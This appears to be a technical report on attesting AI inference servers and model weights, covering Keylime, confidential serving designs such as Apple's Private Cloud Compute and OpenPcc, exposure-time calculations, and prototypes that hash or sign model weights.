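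Amazon can also detect signs of a possible compromise after boot. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the controller never opens a connection on the network that manages the servers and only answers requests. An attempt to open one would therefore indicate a firmware bug or a possible compromise, and AWS has designed the service to react and alert its operators. This rule covers the controller, not the software that a customer runs on the main processors.

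None of these companies reports how many machines fail, how many failures turn out to be attacks, or how long a failing machine keeps its access. Complete internal records would not give a detection rate either, because they would omit any attack that passed every check and left no other trace. To estimate the rate, an operator would have to tamper with some of its own machines and count how many the checks detect. Researchers have published small tests of this kind with Keylime, an open-source attestation system.

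### Repeated checks with Keylime

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory created Keylime, and Red Hat now helps develop it. Keylime's *Additional Reading* lists a 2021 MIT article about the software's deployment to IBM's cloud. An agent program on each server collects TPM quotes and logs, a registrar keeps a record of each TPM's keys, and a verifier compares the evidence with the operator's policy.

The manual for version 7.14.2, from Keylime (2026), gives a default interval of two seconds between checks. Because Keylime can read Linux's IMA log of measured files, it can detect an unapproved program that starts long after boot. But some of the defaults and examples are permissive:

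- The default boot policy is named "accept-all", and the verifier evaluates the boot log only once.
- The example IMA policy skips the layered file system that containers commonly use. Many operators run serving engines in containers, so an operator who copies the example could fail to measure the engine at all.

*PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting applications, describes an earlier experimental study of Keylime and IMA in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms. The researchers also found five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade detection. Policies that update automatically reduce these problems.

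When a server fails a check, the verifier can send a signed revocation notice that identifies the server and its certificate. Keylime's *Secure Payloads* explains that the other servers have to act on the notice, because a compromised server could ignore it. They might revoke the failed server's certificate, block the server with a firewall, or remove its login key from their lists. Keylime can also send the notice to a web address, which would let an operator connect the notices to a gateway or scheduler.

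*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) reports how long this process took on rented physical servers. The researchers ran a script that was not on the approved list. Keylime could detect such violations in under a second. After about three seconds in total, the other servers had dropped their encrypted connections to the offending server and would not accept new ones. The test shows that automatic withdrawal can be fast, but the script was harmless and did nothing to avoid detection. The researchers also found no noticeable slowdown from IMA when they compiled the Linux kernel, a task that opens and runs many files.

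### Connecting attestation to Kubernetes

A Kubernetes cluster gives each machine, or node, permission to use certain cluster resources. *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that grants and revokes these permissions based on the results of Keylime's integrity checks. The prototype is designed for machines outside secure data centres, where an attacker might have physical access.

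The prototype records one of four states for each node. A new node starts as "unregistered". It becomes "registered" once the registrar has confirmed its TPM's identity, and "attested" once the verifier has accepted its boot measurements. The node can decrypt the credentials it needs to join the cluster only after it is attested. If a check fails during enrolment or later, the verifier changes the state to "unattested", and a controller program removes the node's permissions.

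Thijsman and colleagues used a Dell laptop as the node and a cluster with one small worker machine. They tried three scenarios:

- A node with approved software passed attestation 11 seconds after first contact and joined the cluster.
- A node with an unknown kernel failed. The controller learned of the failure within 7 seconds, and the node never received its credentials.
- A node that had already joined restarted with a bad kernel. The controller removed its permissions, but the paper doesn't give the time this took.

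Across 50 runs of the first scenario, attestation added an average of 10.28 seconds to startup, for a total of 20.91 seconds. That is a short delay for an inference server that then runs for days. The experiment doesn't show how the system would perform with thousands of nodes, or how quickly it would withdraw a node that was already serving users.

Removing a failed node's Kubernetes permissions also does not fully withdraw it from service. In the prototype, the node kept full access to the local network. The operator of an inference fleet would still need to remove the server from the gateway's pool and isolate it from the network.

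Thijsman and colleagues also criticise limiting the result to pass or fail. They suggest that a node with an older kernel could lose access to sensitive work but continue with other jobs.

### How long a compromised server stays in service

Suppose a fleet checks each server every T seconds. Verification takes v seconds, and cutting off a failed server takes c seconds. If an attacker makes a detectable change just after a check, the change goes unnoticed for almost T seconds, so the longest exposure is

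T + v + c

If the change is equally likely to come at any moment between two checks, the average wait for the next check is T/2, and the average exposure is

T/2 + v + c

This example uses three seconds for v and c together, as in the test by Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues. That figure may include some waiting for the next check, so the results may be slightly too high.

| Time between checks | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
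|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1 minute | 33 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 1 hour | about 30 minutes | about 1 hour |

With checks every minute, nearly all of the delay is spent waiting for the next check, so faster verification would help little. During a 33-second delay, an attacker could copy about 410 gigabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, roughly half the weights of the 405-billion-parameter model in vLLM's example. Copying a decryption key would take far less than a second. Limits on outgoing traffic may therefore matter as much as frequent checks.

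If a fleet attests servers only when they start, T is the time between restarts. A server that restarts every 30 days would have an average exposure of about 15 days.

Short-lived credentials also limit exposure, because a server must pass a new attestation to renew them. If a credential expires after L seconds, a server compromised just after a renewal keeps its access for almost L seconds. If servers renew exactly at expiry, the average exposure is L/2 seconds.

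Servers need to renew their credentials early in case the verifier is briefly unavailable. If credentials last L seconds and servers renew them every R seconds, the longest exposure after a compromise is L and the average is L − R/2. With five-minute credentials renewed every two and a half minutes, the longest is 300 seconds and the average is 225. Healthy servers can keep running through a verifier outage of up to L − R seconds, which is 150 seconds here. Lengthening this grace period makes outages less harmful but gives attackers more time.

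In this example, checks every minute would remove the server much sooner than credential expiry would. But a check helps only if the revocation message reaches the systems that must act on it, and an attacker may be able to block that message. Expiry works without a message, provided that other systems enforce the expiry date and close connections that are already open. A fleet can use both methods, so that the server loses access as soon as either one takes effect.

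Neither calculation applies to attacks that attestation can't detect, such as code injected into a running process. The server would keep renewing its credentials.

### Repair and readmission

Reimaging removes altered files from a server's disk, but it may not remove malicious firmware from a GPU, network card or management controller. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues note that their 2019 system could not check such components. A server could then be reimaged, pass its next attestation and still be compromised.

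Reinstalling the same software doesn't help if the attacker got in through a bug in it. The operator has to install a corrected version and stop accepting the old one, as Google does when it seals new credentials to a new kernel. In the talk *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale*, Andersen (2021) named scalable recovery from firmware vulnerabilities as a primary goal of Google's attestation framework.

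Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues keep a new server in an isolated "airlock" while they check it, then move it to either the customer's network or a "rejected" state. Attestation added about 25% to the time needed to prepare a server. But their prototype could check only one server at a time, and preparation slowed substantially when they started 16 servers at once. An operator restoring a large fleet after a faulty rollout would need to check many servers in parallel.

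According to NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation*, NICo, the company's software for managing physical servers, can check a server when it first joins and again whenever a customer returns it. A server that fails doesn't receive the certificates it needs to communicate with the management system, and it tries again every minute for up to ten years.

NICo adopts a server's own initial measurements as the approved reference values, on the assumption that the server is uncompromised at first. If an attacker had already altered the server, later checks would accept the altered state. Administrators can also set NICo to approve all new measurements automatically. This gets a new site running quickly, but attestation then no longer blocks unapproved software.

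### The verifier as a target

An attacker who controls the verifier can make a compromised server pass attestation. Keylime's *Attestation Security* also counts making healthy servers fail as a successful attack, because systems that act on the verdicts could then trigger failures across the network. In an inference fleet, the attacker could use automatic withdrawal to shut down the service. Limiting how many servers the system can withdraw at once would reduce the damage.

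Other parts of the attestation system need protection too. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) points out that Keylime trusts its registrar without proof that it is reliable. If an attacker compromises the registrar, every attestation that relies on its false records becomes doubtful. Red Hat proposes keeping the records in a tamper-resistant log, which would help identify the affected results but would not prevent the attack.

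Keylime's manual warns operators never to give a server's agent a client certificate from the certificate authority that the verifier trusts to identify administrators. The verifier could treat an agent with such a certificate as an administrator, who can change policies and reactivate failed servers.

The verifier can also cause an outage without an attacker. In an experimental Keylime mode, servers send their own evidence, and the verifier marks a server as failed if it receives nothing for five times the checking interval. By default, this limit is ten seconds, which is shorter than the agent's default reporting interval of 60 seconds. According to the manual, operators should set the reporting interval below the limit. Even with suitable settings, a network fault between the verifier and the fleet could make every server time out together. Those servers would then have to register again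 or wait for an administrator to reactivate them.

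## Confidential serving designs: withholding keys and requests from failing servers

Google withholds a machine's network credential until the machine has booted approved software. Confidential serving designs do the same with the key that decrypts a model's weights and with the text of users' requests. A server that fails attestation may still be running and connected, but it holds only encrypted files and can't read the messages it receives.

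Withholding the key protects the model's owner, and withholding requests protects the users. A design can do either or both.

### How a server gets the key to a model

Before deployment, the model's owner encrypts the weights, often with two keys. One key encrypts the weights, and a second, which stays inside a key management service, encrypts the first. The owner can then keep the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage, because a copy is useless without the key.

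NVIDIA's reference architecture runs each Kubernetes pod, a group of containers that start together, inside its own small confidential virtual machine. When a new pod needs a model, NVIDIA describes these steps:

1. An attestation agent inside the virtual machine contacts a key broker, which runs elsewhere.
2. The agent collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU and sends them to the broker.
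3. The broker forwards them to an attestation service.
4. The attestation service compares the reports with its policy and reference values. It can pass some of this work to NVIDIA's or Intel's own verification service.
5. If the reports pass, the broker gives the agent a token.
6. The agent uses the token to request a particular key. The broker fetches the key from the key management service and sends it to a second program inside the virtual machine.
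7. That program gives the key to the serving software, which decrypts the weights in protected memory.

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program that loads the weights (the loader) must not contain any of the model owner's secrets, since an attacker could extract them from its files. The same loader can therefore load many models. Its measurement shows which loader is running but not which model it has loaded, so the key service also needs rules about which keys each loader may receive.

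### What it means to fail closed

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists tests for an operator to run on a new installation. In several of them, the operator deliberately breaks something and confirms that the server doesn't get its key.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Start an approved pod | It receives a harmless test key, but only after passing attestation |
| Change the software image or launch settings | It receives no key |
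| Use a GPU that is not in confidential mode | The launch, the attestation or the key release fails |
| Let the verifier's certificates or revocation data expire | Attestation fails before any key release |
| Make the key service unavailable | The workload stops with an error that staff can act on |
| Disable the model's key | Decryption fails at startup |
| Try to debug the pod or copy its memory | The attempt fails, or goes through an emergency procedure that doesn't expose the model |

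These are requirements, and NVIDIA doesn't report how many installations meet them.

NVIDIA also expects each refusal to come with a reason, so that staff can tell a changed kernel from an expired certificate.

The damage from an outage at the key service depends on how many servers restart while it lasts. In a fleet of 7,200 servers that each restart once every 30 days, at random times, about ten restart each hour, so a one-hour outage would keep about ten out of service. But if a power failure restarts the whole fleet during that hour, none of the 7,200 can load its model. Expired revocation data would have the same effect.

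### Disabling a key does not stop a running server

A running server already has readable weights in its memory, so it can keep answering requests after the model's owner disables the key. NVIDIA's test for a disabled key therefore checks for a failure "during boot or startup".

To withdraw a running server, somebody also has to stop its virtual machine. The data centre's operator can always do this, but a model owner who rents space there has to rely on the operator to do so.

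If the attacker got in through a bug in approved software, the owner should disable the key or remove the software version from the approved list before stopping the pod. Otherwise, Kubernetes may automatically restart the pod, which will then pass attestation and receive the key again.

A model owner could also approve only serving software that erases the weights unless it regularly renews its permission. Like a short-lived credential, this would limit how long an intact server could keep running after the owner disabled the key. But an attacker who controlled the serving software could skip the erasure.

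### Where the key service should run

An attacker who controls the key service doesn't need to compromise a server at all. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it:

- The cloud provider's own key management service is the most convenient, and may already support rules based on attestation. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account could edit those rules and decrypt the weights directly.
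- A key service on the model owner's own machine avoids that risk. The owner then has to protect the keys and the network connection, and to write software that checks attestation evidence correctly.
- A key service inside the inference server's TEE can create the key there and never let it leave. This is difficult to build because some confidential virtual machines have no permanent storage. One workaround keeps the key in the encrypted memory of a machine that never shuts down.

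The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, and the top two are meant to resist attackers up to the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, those two levels effectively require the third option. This option makes the key harder to steal, but it may make withdrawal harder because the owner no longer has a separate service where it can disable the key.

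For especially risky models, the owner can keep the key service offline except when an approved server needs to decrypt the weights. This gives an attacker fewer chances to request the key. If a person has to bring the service online each time, though, a replacement server can't start automatically after a failure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key, which could reveal requests from unexpected machines.

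### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes the software that these servers run and records measurements of it in a public log. The user's device checks servers against this log and encrypts a request only for those whose measurements appear there. If Apple's network delivered the request to any other server, that server couldn't decrypt it.

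Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the part of the system that runs on Apple's devices. They found that one background program both validates a server's attestation and sends the request. A request works as follows:

1. Apple's identity service gives the device a token that shows it may use PCC.
2. The device exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens.
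3. The device encrypts its request, attaches a one-time token and sends both through a relay that another company runs.
4. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token, and a server decrypts the request and answers it.

The relay can see the device's internet address but not the request, and it hides the address from the server that handles the request. PCC also chooses servers at random, so an attacker who has compromised one server can't easily direct a particular person's requests to it.

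Apple requires PCC servers to keep no user data after they respond. This also simplifies withdrawal, because a replacement server has no stored conversations to recover.

### Who holds the keys, and who can rebuild the software

*OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that compares confidential serving designs and presents a new one, criticises PCC's reliance on Apple. For the original servers, Apple makes the chips, certifies them and runs the service. An attacker or insider who obtained Apple's certification key could certify a fake server that reported approved measurements. The public log wouldn't expose the fake server, because the software it reported would be in the log.

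The paper also points out that PCC lacks reproducible builds, because Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of the source and build process. Dittmar and colleagues make the same objection and add that the programs lack internal names, which would make them easier to analyse.

In their experiments, the live service accepted tokens with the signature blanked out, even though Apple's published source code checks the signature on the device's first token. The service also accepted the same one-time token between two and five times. These faults show that the service can behave differently from its public source. They affect which devices may use PCC, and they don't let an unapproved server read requests.

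Apple has partly answered the first objection. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple is extending the system to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan chips. For any component that an attacker could use to steal user data, Apple requires evidence from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies, so a key stolen from one company would not be enough to fake a server.

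Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC to defend against supply-chain tampering. If devices check the ledger, they could reject a genuine chip that was never part of the fleet. Because Apple can't delete records, it would presumably have to add a new one to retire a faulty machine. The announcement doesn't explain how this works.

The extension has some further protections:

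- NVIDIA's design treats the host operating system as untrusted and relies on encryption to keep it out. Apple also includes the host's firmware and operating system in its checks, because a malicious host might infer secrets from outside the encrypted memory.
- A separate process reads the incoming network data for each request, and Apple frequently restarts the shared inference software. An attacker who breaks in through a malformed request would have to do so again after each restart. Apple doesn't say how often the restarts happen.
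- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys, so a bug in the inference software would not directly expose them.

Apple said that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the first servers may have had fewer.

On the second objection, Apple promises to publish every program in the new system, provide research tools, and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. This lets outsiders inspect the software, but it isn't the same as a reproducible build. Apple still decides which software its devices accept, so the extension helps users worried about tampering by outsiders more than users worried about Apple itself.

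### OpenPcc

The OpenPcc prototype applies a similar approach to hardware that anyone can buy. Its source code is public, and its builds are meant to be reproducible. Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the hardware instead of the company running the service.

The server creates a key pair at startup and sends its processor and GPU evidence to Intel's verification service. Intel returns a signed token, which a gateway caches and passes to the user's software. That software checks Intel's signature and the reported state of the machine. It then checks that the public key it has received belongs to the attested server, by recomputing a value in the token:

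SHA-512(verifier's nonce || server's public key)

If the values differ, the user's software sends nothing. Otherwise, it encrypts requests so that only that server can read them. The server erases the prompt and its KV cache before it returns each answer.

The prototype is more permissive than its design suggests. The user's software accepts a processor whose security firmware Intel has marked "OutOfDate", so a server with known vulnerabilities could still receive requests. The listed checks also include a measurement of the virtual machine's firmware but no separate measurement of the serving engine. A modified engine could therefore pass unless the firmware measurement indirectly covers software loaded later.

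Intel's tokens last five minutes, so users who already hold one could keep sending requests to a failed server for up to that long.

A shorter token would speed up withdrawal but increase the cost of checking. Obtaining a new one takes about 2,032 milliseconds, and the remaining checks take 1.53 milliseconds. If N requests share a token, the average cost per request in milliseconds is

2,032/N + 1.53

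At the prototype's measured speed, a single stream of 128-token answers completes about 41 requests a minute. A token valid for one minute would add about 51 milliseconds per request, and one valid for five minutes would add about 11. Sharing each token among many users on a busy server would add much less per request.

### What confidential mode costs

The *OpenPcc* tests used one machine with an Intel Xeon processor and one NVIDIA H100. It ran Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on vLLM. The researchers tested 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, and compared the results with the same setup without hardware protection.

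Confidential mode typically increased the median wait for the first token by 6.73%. The largest increase was 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt, because the fixed overhead is large compared with such a small job. For the largest jobs, where the first token already took about 2.7 seconds, the increase was below 1%. Once an answer had started, tokens typically arrived 3.78% more slowly. Confidential mode was slightly faster in two combinations, which the paper attributes to noise, so differences of a few percent may not be precise.

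Comparing OpenPcc with vLLM running alone would wrongly attribute to confidential computing most of the slowdown caused by routing and converting messages. With 64 simultaneous prompts of 1,024 tokens each, running vLLM behind a gateway without any protection reduced the speed of each answer from 63 tokens per second to 26.

These results may not hold for larger models. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs many GPUs, and a test with one GPU doesn't measure the overhead of protecting data that passes between GPUs. The test also ran the user's software on the same physical machine as the server.

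Erasing the KV cache also adds computation in long conversations, because the server has to reprocess all the earlier text for every new message. A benchmark of separate prompts wouldn't show this.

OLLM (2025), which sells access to confidential models from the cloud company Phala, puts the slowdown in Phala's system at about 0.5% to 5%. It doesn't describe how this was tested, but the range is similar to the result for token speed in *OpenPcc*. Computing directly on encrypted data is still far slower. *OpenPcc* cites one such system, THOR, which generates about 0.2 tokens per second, compared with 88 for a single stream in *OpenPcc*'s own prototype.

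### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. The service processes prompts in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI had not disclosed the technical details, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report from the same week. So it is unclear who approves the servers, or whether a customer's own software can refuse one.

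OpenAI has said more about a companion system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse without letting staff read customers' text. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company planned to publish a technical white paper on it in September. One option under development stores customers' text on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys the customers control. A customer could presumably withhold those keys, but the announcement doesn't mention attestation or refusing servers.

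In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on this kind of infrastructure, lists incidents and software updates among its challenges. Both are difficult because staff who can't look inside a server have less information when it fails.

### Who can withdraw a server

| Design | Who approves the software | Who refuses a server | What the server loses |
|---|---|---|---|
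| NVIDIA | Whoever sets the key broker's policy | The key broker | The model's key, at the next start |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The model's owner; users too, if they can audit the code | The key service, and the user's software if it encrypts requests for the TEE | The model's key, readable requests, or both |
| Apple | Apple | The user's device | Readable requests |
| OpenPcc | The service provider publishes measurements, and the user's software applies a policy | The user's software | Readable requests, once the current token expires |

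The operator can also disconnect or switch off a server in any of these designs, but the designs differ in who else can refuse to use it. A bank that runs its own OpenPcc client could reject a server with out-of-date firmware even if the service provider accepted it. An iPhone user cannot make that choice because the device applies Apple's rules.

Refusing a measurement withdraws every server that runs that software version. To withdraw a single machine, such as one with a faulty GPU, the operator has to remove it from the gateway's pool, or the checks have to include the identity of its hardware.

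Checks on users' devices also make mistakes harder to undo. If a software rollout reached Apple's servers before the public log was up to date, users' devices would refuse to send requests to those servers, and Apple's data centre staff couldn't override them. Dittmar and colleagues saw a small example of this kind of failure when they made a Mac use expired one-time tokens. The Mac reported that the service was unavailable and didn't request new tokens.

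## Prototypes: attesting model weights and serving software

Confidential serving designs give a model's key only to an approved loader, but the loader's measurement doesn't show which model it has loaded. In 2026 several research groups published prototypes that add the weights to the signed evidence. Some also link individual answers to the weights that produced them.

### How a model differs from an ordinary program

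| | Ordinary server program | Served model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually megabytes | Up to a terabyte or more, plus the serving software |
| When it loads | During boot or soon after | After boot, often from network storage |
| How often it changes | At each software release | Also with each new model, adapter or setting, sometimes while the server is running |
| Whether outsiders can inspect it | Yes, if the source is public | They can read published weights, but the numbers don't explain what the model will do |
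| What a matching hash proves | With a reproducible build, that the program came from known source code | That the weights are the same as the approved copy |

Users can calculate the reference value for published weights themselves, just as they can for a reproducible open-source program. If the weights are secret, users have to trust the developer's claim about what the reference value represents.

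### Adding the weights to the evidence

A server usually loads the weights after the processor has taken the launch measurement, so two servers with the same launch measurement may run different models. The GPU's report doesn't cover the weights either.

A small model can simply go into the boot image. For larger models, one remedy is to have measured software hash the weights. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the steps for an open-source inference server in a confidential virtual machine:

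1. The launch measurement and Linux's log of measured files identify the server software.
2. That software hashes the weights it loads.
3. It puts the digest into the signed report, a runtime register or the log.
4. The verifier checks the software's measurements, then compares the weight digest with the approved one.

The verifier can trust the digest only because it has already checked the program that computed it. An attacker could write a server that always reports the approved digest, but that server would have a different measurement.

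The other remedy is dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks a read-only disk block by block. Whoever prepares the disk hashes every block, hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until one root hash remains. Whenever the server reads a block, the kernel checks it against the root hash, and the read fails if the block has changed. The evidence then needs to include only the root hash.

COCOON, a network whose members run AI models inside confidential virtual machines, uses dm-verity because models are too large for TDX's own measurements. According to COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, a script downloads a particular version of a model and packs its files in a fixed order with standardised timestamps, so anyone who repeats the process should get the same root hash. Each server advertises its model's name and root hash, so a client can notice if the server offers a cheaper model.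 COCOON currently supports only one GPU per virtual machine, which rules out the largest models.

A server can also check the right file and then load the wrong one. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, tested this by replacing a weight file just after the server had checked its hash. One version of their loader reopened the file by name after the check, so it loaded the replacement, and all 180 test outputs changed. The other version kept the checked bytes in memory and built the model from those, and none of its 180 outputs changed.

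A read-only disk image also prevents the swap. When the researchers used one, both loaders gave identical outputs, and all 24 attempts to write to the image failed. None of these methods detects a change that happens after the weights are in memory, such as a bit flip.

### How long it takes to hash a model

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. If one processor core hashes 2 gigabytes per second, the job takes

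1,000 GB / 2 GB per second = 500 seconds

With 32 cores in parallel, it takes about 16 seconds, but only if storage can deliver 64 gigabytes per second. If storage delivers only 10, the job takes at least 100 seconds, however many cores the server has.

Real systems can be much slower. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) hashed three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in 58 to 65 seconds. If the weights used two bytes per parameter, as is common, that is about 0.27 gigabytes per second. At that speed, a terabyte would take about an hour. They wrote their measurement code in Python and calculated a single SHA-256 hash over all the weights, so a different implementation could probably be much faster.

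A single SHA-256 hash can't use many cores, because each step needs the result of the previous one. The solution is to split the weights into chunks, hash the chunks in parallel, and then hash the list of results. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, do this on a GPU in their system AFTUNE. For a block of data X with m chunks, the combined hash is

H(X) = H(h₀ || h₁ || … || hₘ₋₁)

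where h₀ is the hash of the first chunk, and so on. With chunks of 4,096 numbers, for example, an array of 10 million weights gives 2,442 chunk hashes. These total only about 78 kilobytes, so the last step is quick. Changing any weight, or the order of the chunks, changes the final hash. The chunk size matters too, so everyone who compares hashes has to use the same one.

With a flat list, checking one chunk against the final hash requires all the other chunk hashes. A tree hash, or Merkle tree, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four chunks, the root is

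H(H(h₁ || h₂) || H(h₃ || h₄))

To check the third chunk, a server hashes it and needs only two more values, h₄ and the combined hash of the first pair. A terabyte disk with 4,096-byte blocks has about 244 million blocks, but checking a block takes only about 28 extra hashes. dm-verity groups more hashes at each level, so it needs fewer levels.

Trees are especially useful when a program reads data in an unpredictable order. *PAL*M* (2026), a framework for attesting properties of large generative models and their data, addresses this case for training sets. These can be too large for a TEE's memory, so the program reads random samples from untrusted storage. It has to check each sample as it reads it, because hashing the whole set once at the start would not detect a sample changed later.

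### Signed manifests

A digest must also come from a trustworthy source. Google (2025) points out that one team often trains a foundation model, another fine-tunes it, and the result then goes into an application. Someone could tamper with the files at any of these handovers.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) introduced a standard format for signing models, created by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing software hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate bundle, so the model files stay unchanged. To verify a copy, the recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

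According to OpenSSF, the format works for models of any type and size, and developers can sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or the open-source signing system Sigstore. NVIDIA uses the format to sign every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. The format's software library can hash models with SHA-256 or BLAKE2. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* mentions hashing on GPUs or across several machines only as a future possibility.

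A valid signature doesn't show that a server is using the signed model. A compromised server could skip the check, so the code that verifies the signature has to be part of the measured software. An attacker could also serve an old or different model with a valid signature from the same developer, so the verifier needs to know exactly which model and version to expect.

### What breaks a simple match

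Even on a healthy server, the model in use may not match the approved files byte for byte. The operator then has to measure something else.

**Sharding.** A large model may be split between GPUs in several servers. A single hash of the whole model would force every server to read parts that it doesn't use. If the manifest has a hash for each part, a server can check only its own share. According to its documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing* can hash whole files and sections of files, but not yet individual tensors (the arrays of weights within the files), so the sections may not match the way a serving engine divides the model. The verifier needs a result from every server and a plan of which server should hold which part. Without the plan, it might accept a copy that combines half of one approved version with half of another.

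**Quantisation and repacking.** Quantisation, which might round a weight of 0.4271 to 0.4, changes the hash, as does repacking the weights so that the GPU can read them faster. The operator can convert the model in advance and approve the converted file as a separate model. Alternatively, the evidence can cover the original file, the conversion program and its settings. The verifier then has to trust that the program converts the weights correctly, unless the conversion always produces the same bytes and somebody can repeat it.

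Approving the converted file separately is safer because the two versions may behave differently. Li and colleagues ran the same specialised model on a GPU with a 16-bit base and on a CPU with a 4-bit base. The outputs were identical for only 310 of 400 inputs, although accuracy was similar, at 62% and 60%. The hardware and software differed too, so quantisation may not explain all of the difference.

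**Adapters.** A low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model for one task. For an input h, one layer of the adapted model calculates

Wh + λB(Ah)

where W holds the original weights, A and B are the adapter's two small matrices, and λ controls how strongly the adapter acts. If λ is zero, the adapter does nothing, even though its hash still matches. Li and colleagues confirmed this with 144 test runs. With λ at zero, every output was the same as without the adapter, and with the normal setting every output was different. The evidence therefore has to include λ as well as the adapter's digest. If the server chooses an adapter for each request, it also has to record which one it used for each answer.

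**Live weight updates.** Some servers can load new weights without restarting, so the digest taken at startup no longer matches the weights in use. The update program would have to check the new weights, add their digest to a runtime register and trigger a new attestation. Operators that don't need live updates can disable them, which also removes a route attackers could use. An exploit at the inference provider NEAR AI used a weight-update mechanism of this kind.

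**GPU code compiled at run time.** Serving engines often compile code for the particular GPU they find, so the finished code doesn't exist when the operator approves the software. The operator can compile it beforehand and include it in the approved image. Otherwise, the evidence has to cover the source code, the compiler and its settings. Engines may also cache compiled code. An attacker who can edit the cached files could make the server run altered code while its approved source remains unchanged, so the server should hash the files before using them or turn caching off. Li and colleagues ran their model with caching off.

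Chat templates and the files that turn text into tokens are small and easy to hash. But sampling settings, which control how the server picks each token, may come from the user and change with every request. The operator can measure the default values and permitted limits in advance, and the server can include the values it actually used in the evidence for each answer.

### Attested adapter serving on Intel TDX

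Li and colleagues built a complete service in which a cloud company supplies the server, a second party owns a secret adapter, and a client sends private text. The owner and the client check the server separately, and then the owner sends the adapter's decryption key and the client sends the text. The approved configuration covers the base model, the token files, the adapter and its strength, the numerical precision and the sampling settings.

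The researchers tested the service on a rented TDX server with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Their adapter extracts hotel and restaurant booking details from conversations.

- All three normal boots passed, and the service answered requests.
- The researchers then booted a modified program that still reported the approved program's name. The check failed, and the server received neither the key nor any text.
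- A boot with altered startup parameters failed in the same way.
- Across 400 conversations, the service gave exactly the same tokens as the model running without the service around it.
- The service added about 0.94% to the time per request.

The 0.94% figure excludes the overhead of TDX, because both versions ran inside the same confidential virtual machine. The security test was also small, covering only two tampered boots. As in the OpenPcc prototype, the platform's security firmware was out of date. The researchers' strict policy therefore rejected the server, so they used a looser one for the experiment.

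The service uses one fixed adapter, a very small model and no GPU. Li and colleagues leave switching adapters between requests, and updating a running service, to future work.

### Linking an answer to the weights

A digest from startup shows what a server loaded, but not which model produced a particular answer. Duddu and He's Trusted Model Environment adds a signed record to each answer. The system lets several parties ask questions about private documents without seeing them. It runs on a server with TDX and an NVIDIA H100, and signs

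Sign(H(system prompt, input record, model record, output), nonce)

The input and model records are signed and contain hashes. A user who has the question and the answer can hash both and check whether the hashes match the record.

Getting a new signature from the hardware each time added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time in one application. The researchers reduced this to between 0.003% and 0.005% by creating a signing key inside the TEE and having the hardware attest that key once. The system can also put the records for several users into a Merkle tree and sign only the root. Each user can then check their own record without seeing anyone else's.

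These percentages would probably be higher in an ordinary chat service, because Duddu and He's system also runs a second model to check each answer for leaks. That check takes 8.6 seconds, so signing is a small share of the total time. In another of their applications, measurement and attestation together took about 6 to 11 milliseconds per participant.

The signed records all reuse the weight digest from startup. If the weights changed later, the server would keep signing records with the old digest. An attacker who took over the serving software might also be able to use the signing key to sign false records.

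AFTUNE takes a different approach and checks the calculation itself. It doesn't need a TEE that can hold the whole model:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model.
2. For each request, the server saves the intermediate results between groups of layers and sends the client their hashes.
3. The client later picks one group of layers to check. The provider can't predict which.
4. A TEE loads that group's weights and saved results, and checks their hashes.
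5. The TEE repeats the calculation and compares the outcome with the saved result.

Jin and colleagues used a TEE with 16 gigabytes of memory. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, saving the results made requests 4% to 15% slower, and checking one request took between 6 and 27 seconds. Each request needed about 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes of storage, so a million requests a day would need roughly 1 to 4 terabytes. Cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware are much slower. Jin and colleagues cite one that takes up to 15 minutes for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model.

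The chance of catching a dishonest server depends on how much it changes. If it replaces the whole model, checking any group of layers should reveal this. If it alters only one group out of eight, a single random check has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. After n checks on separate requests, the chance of at least one detection is
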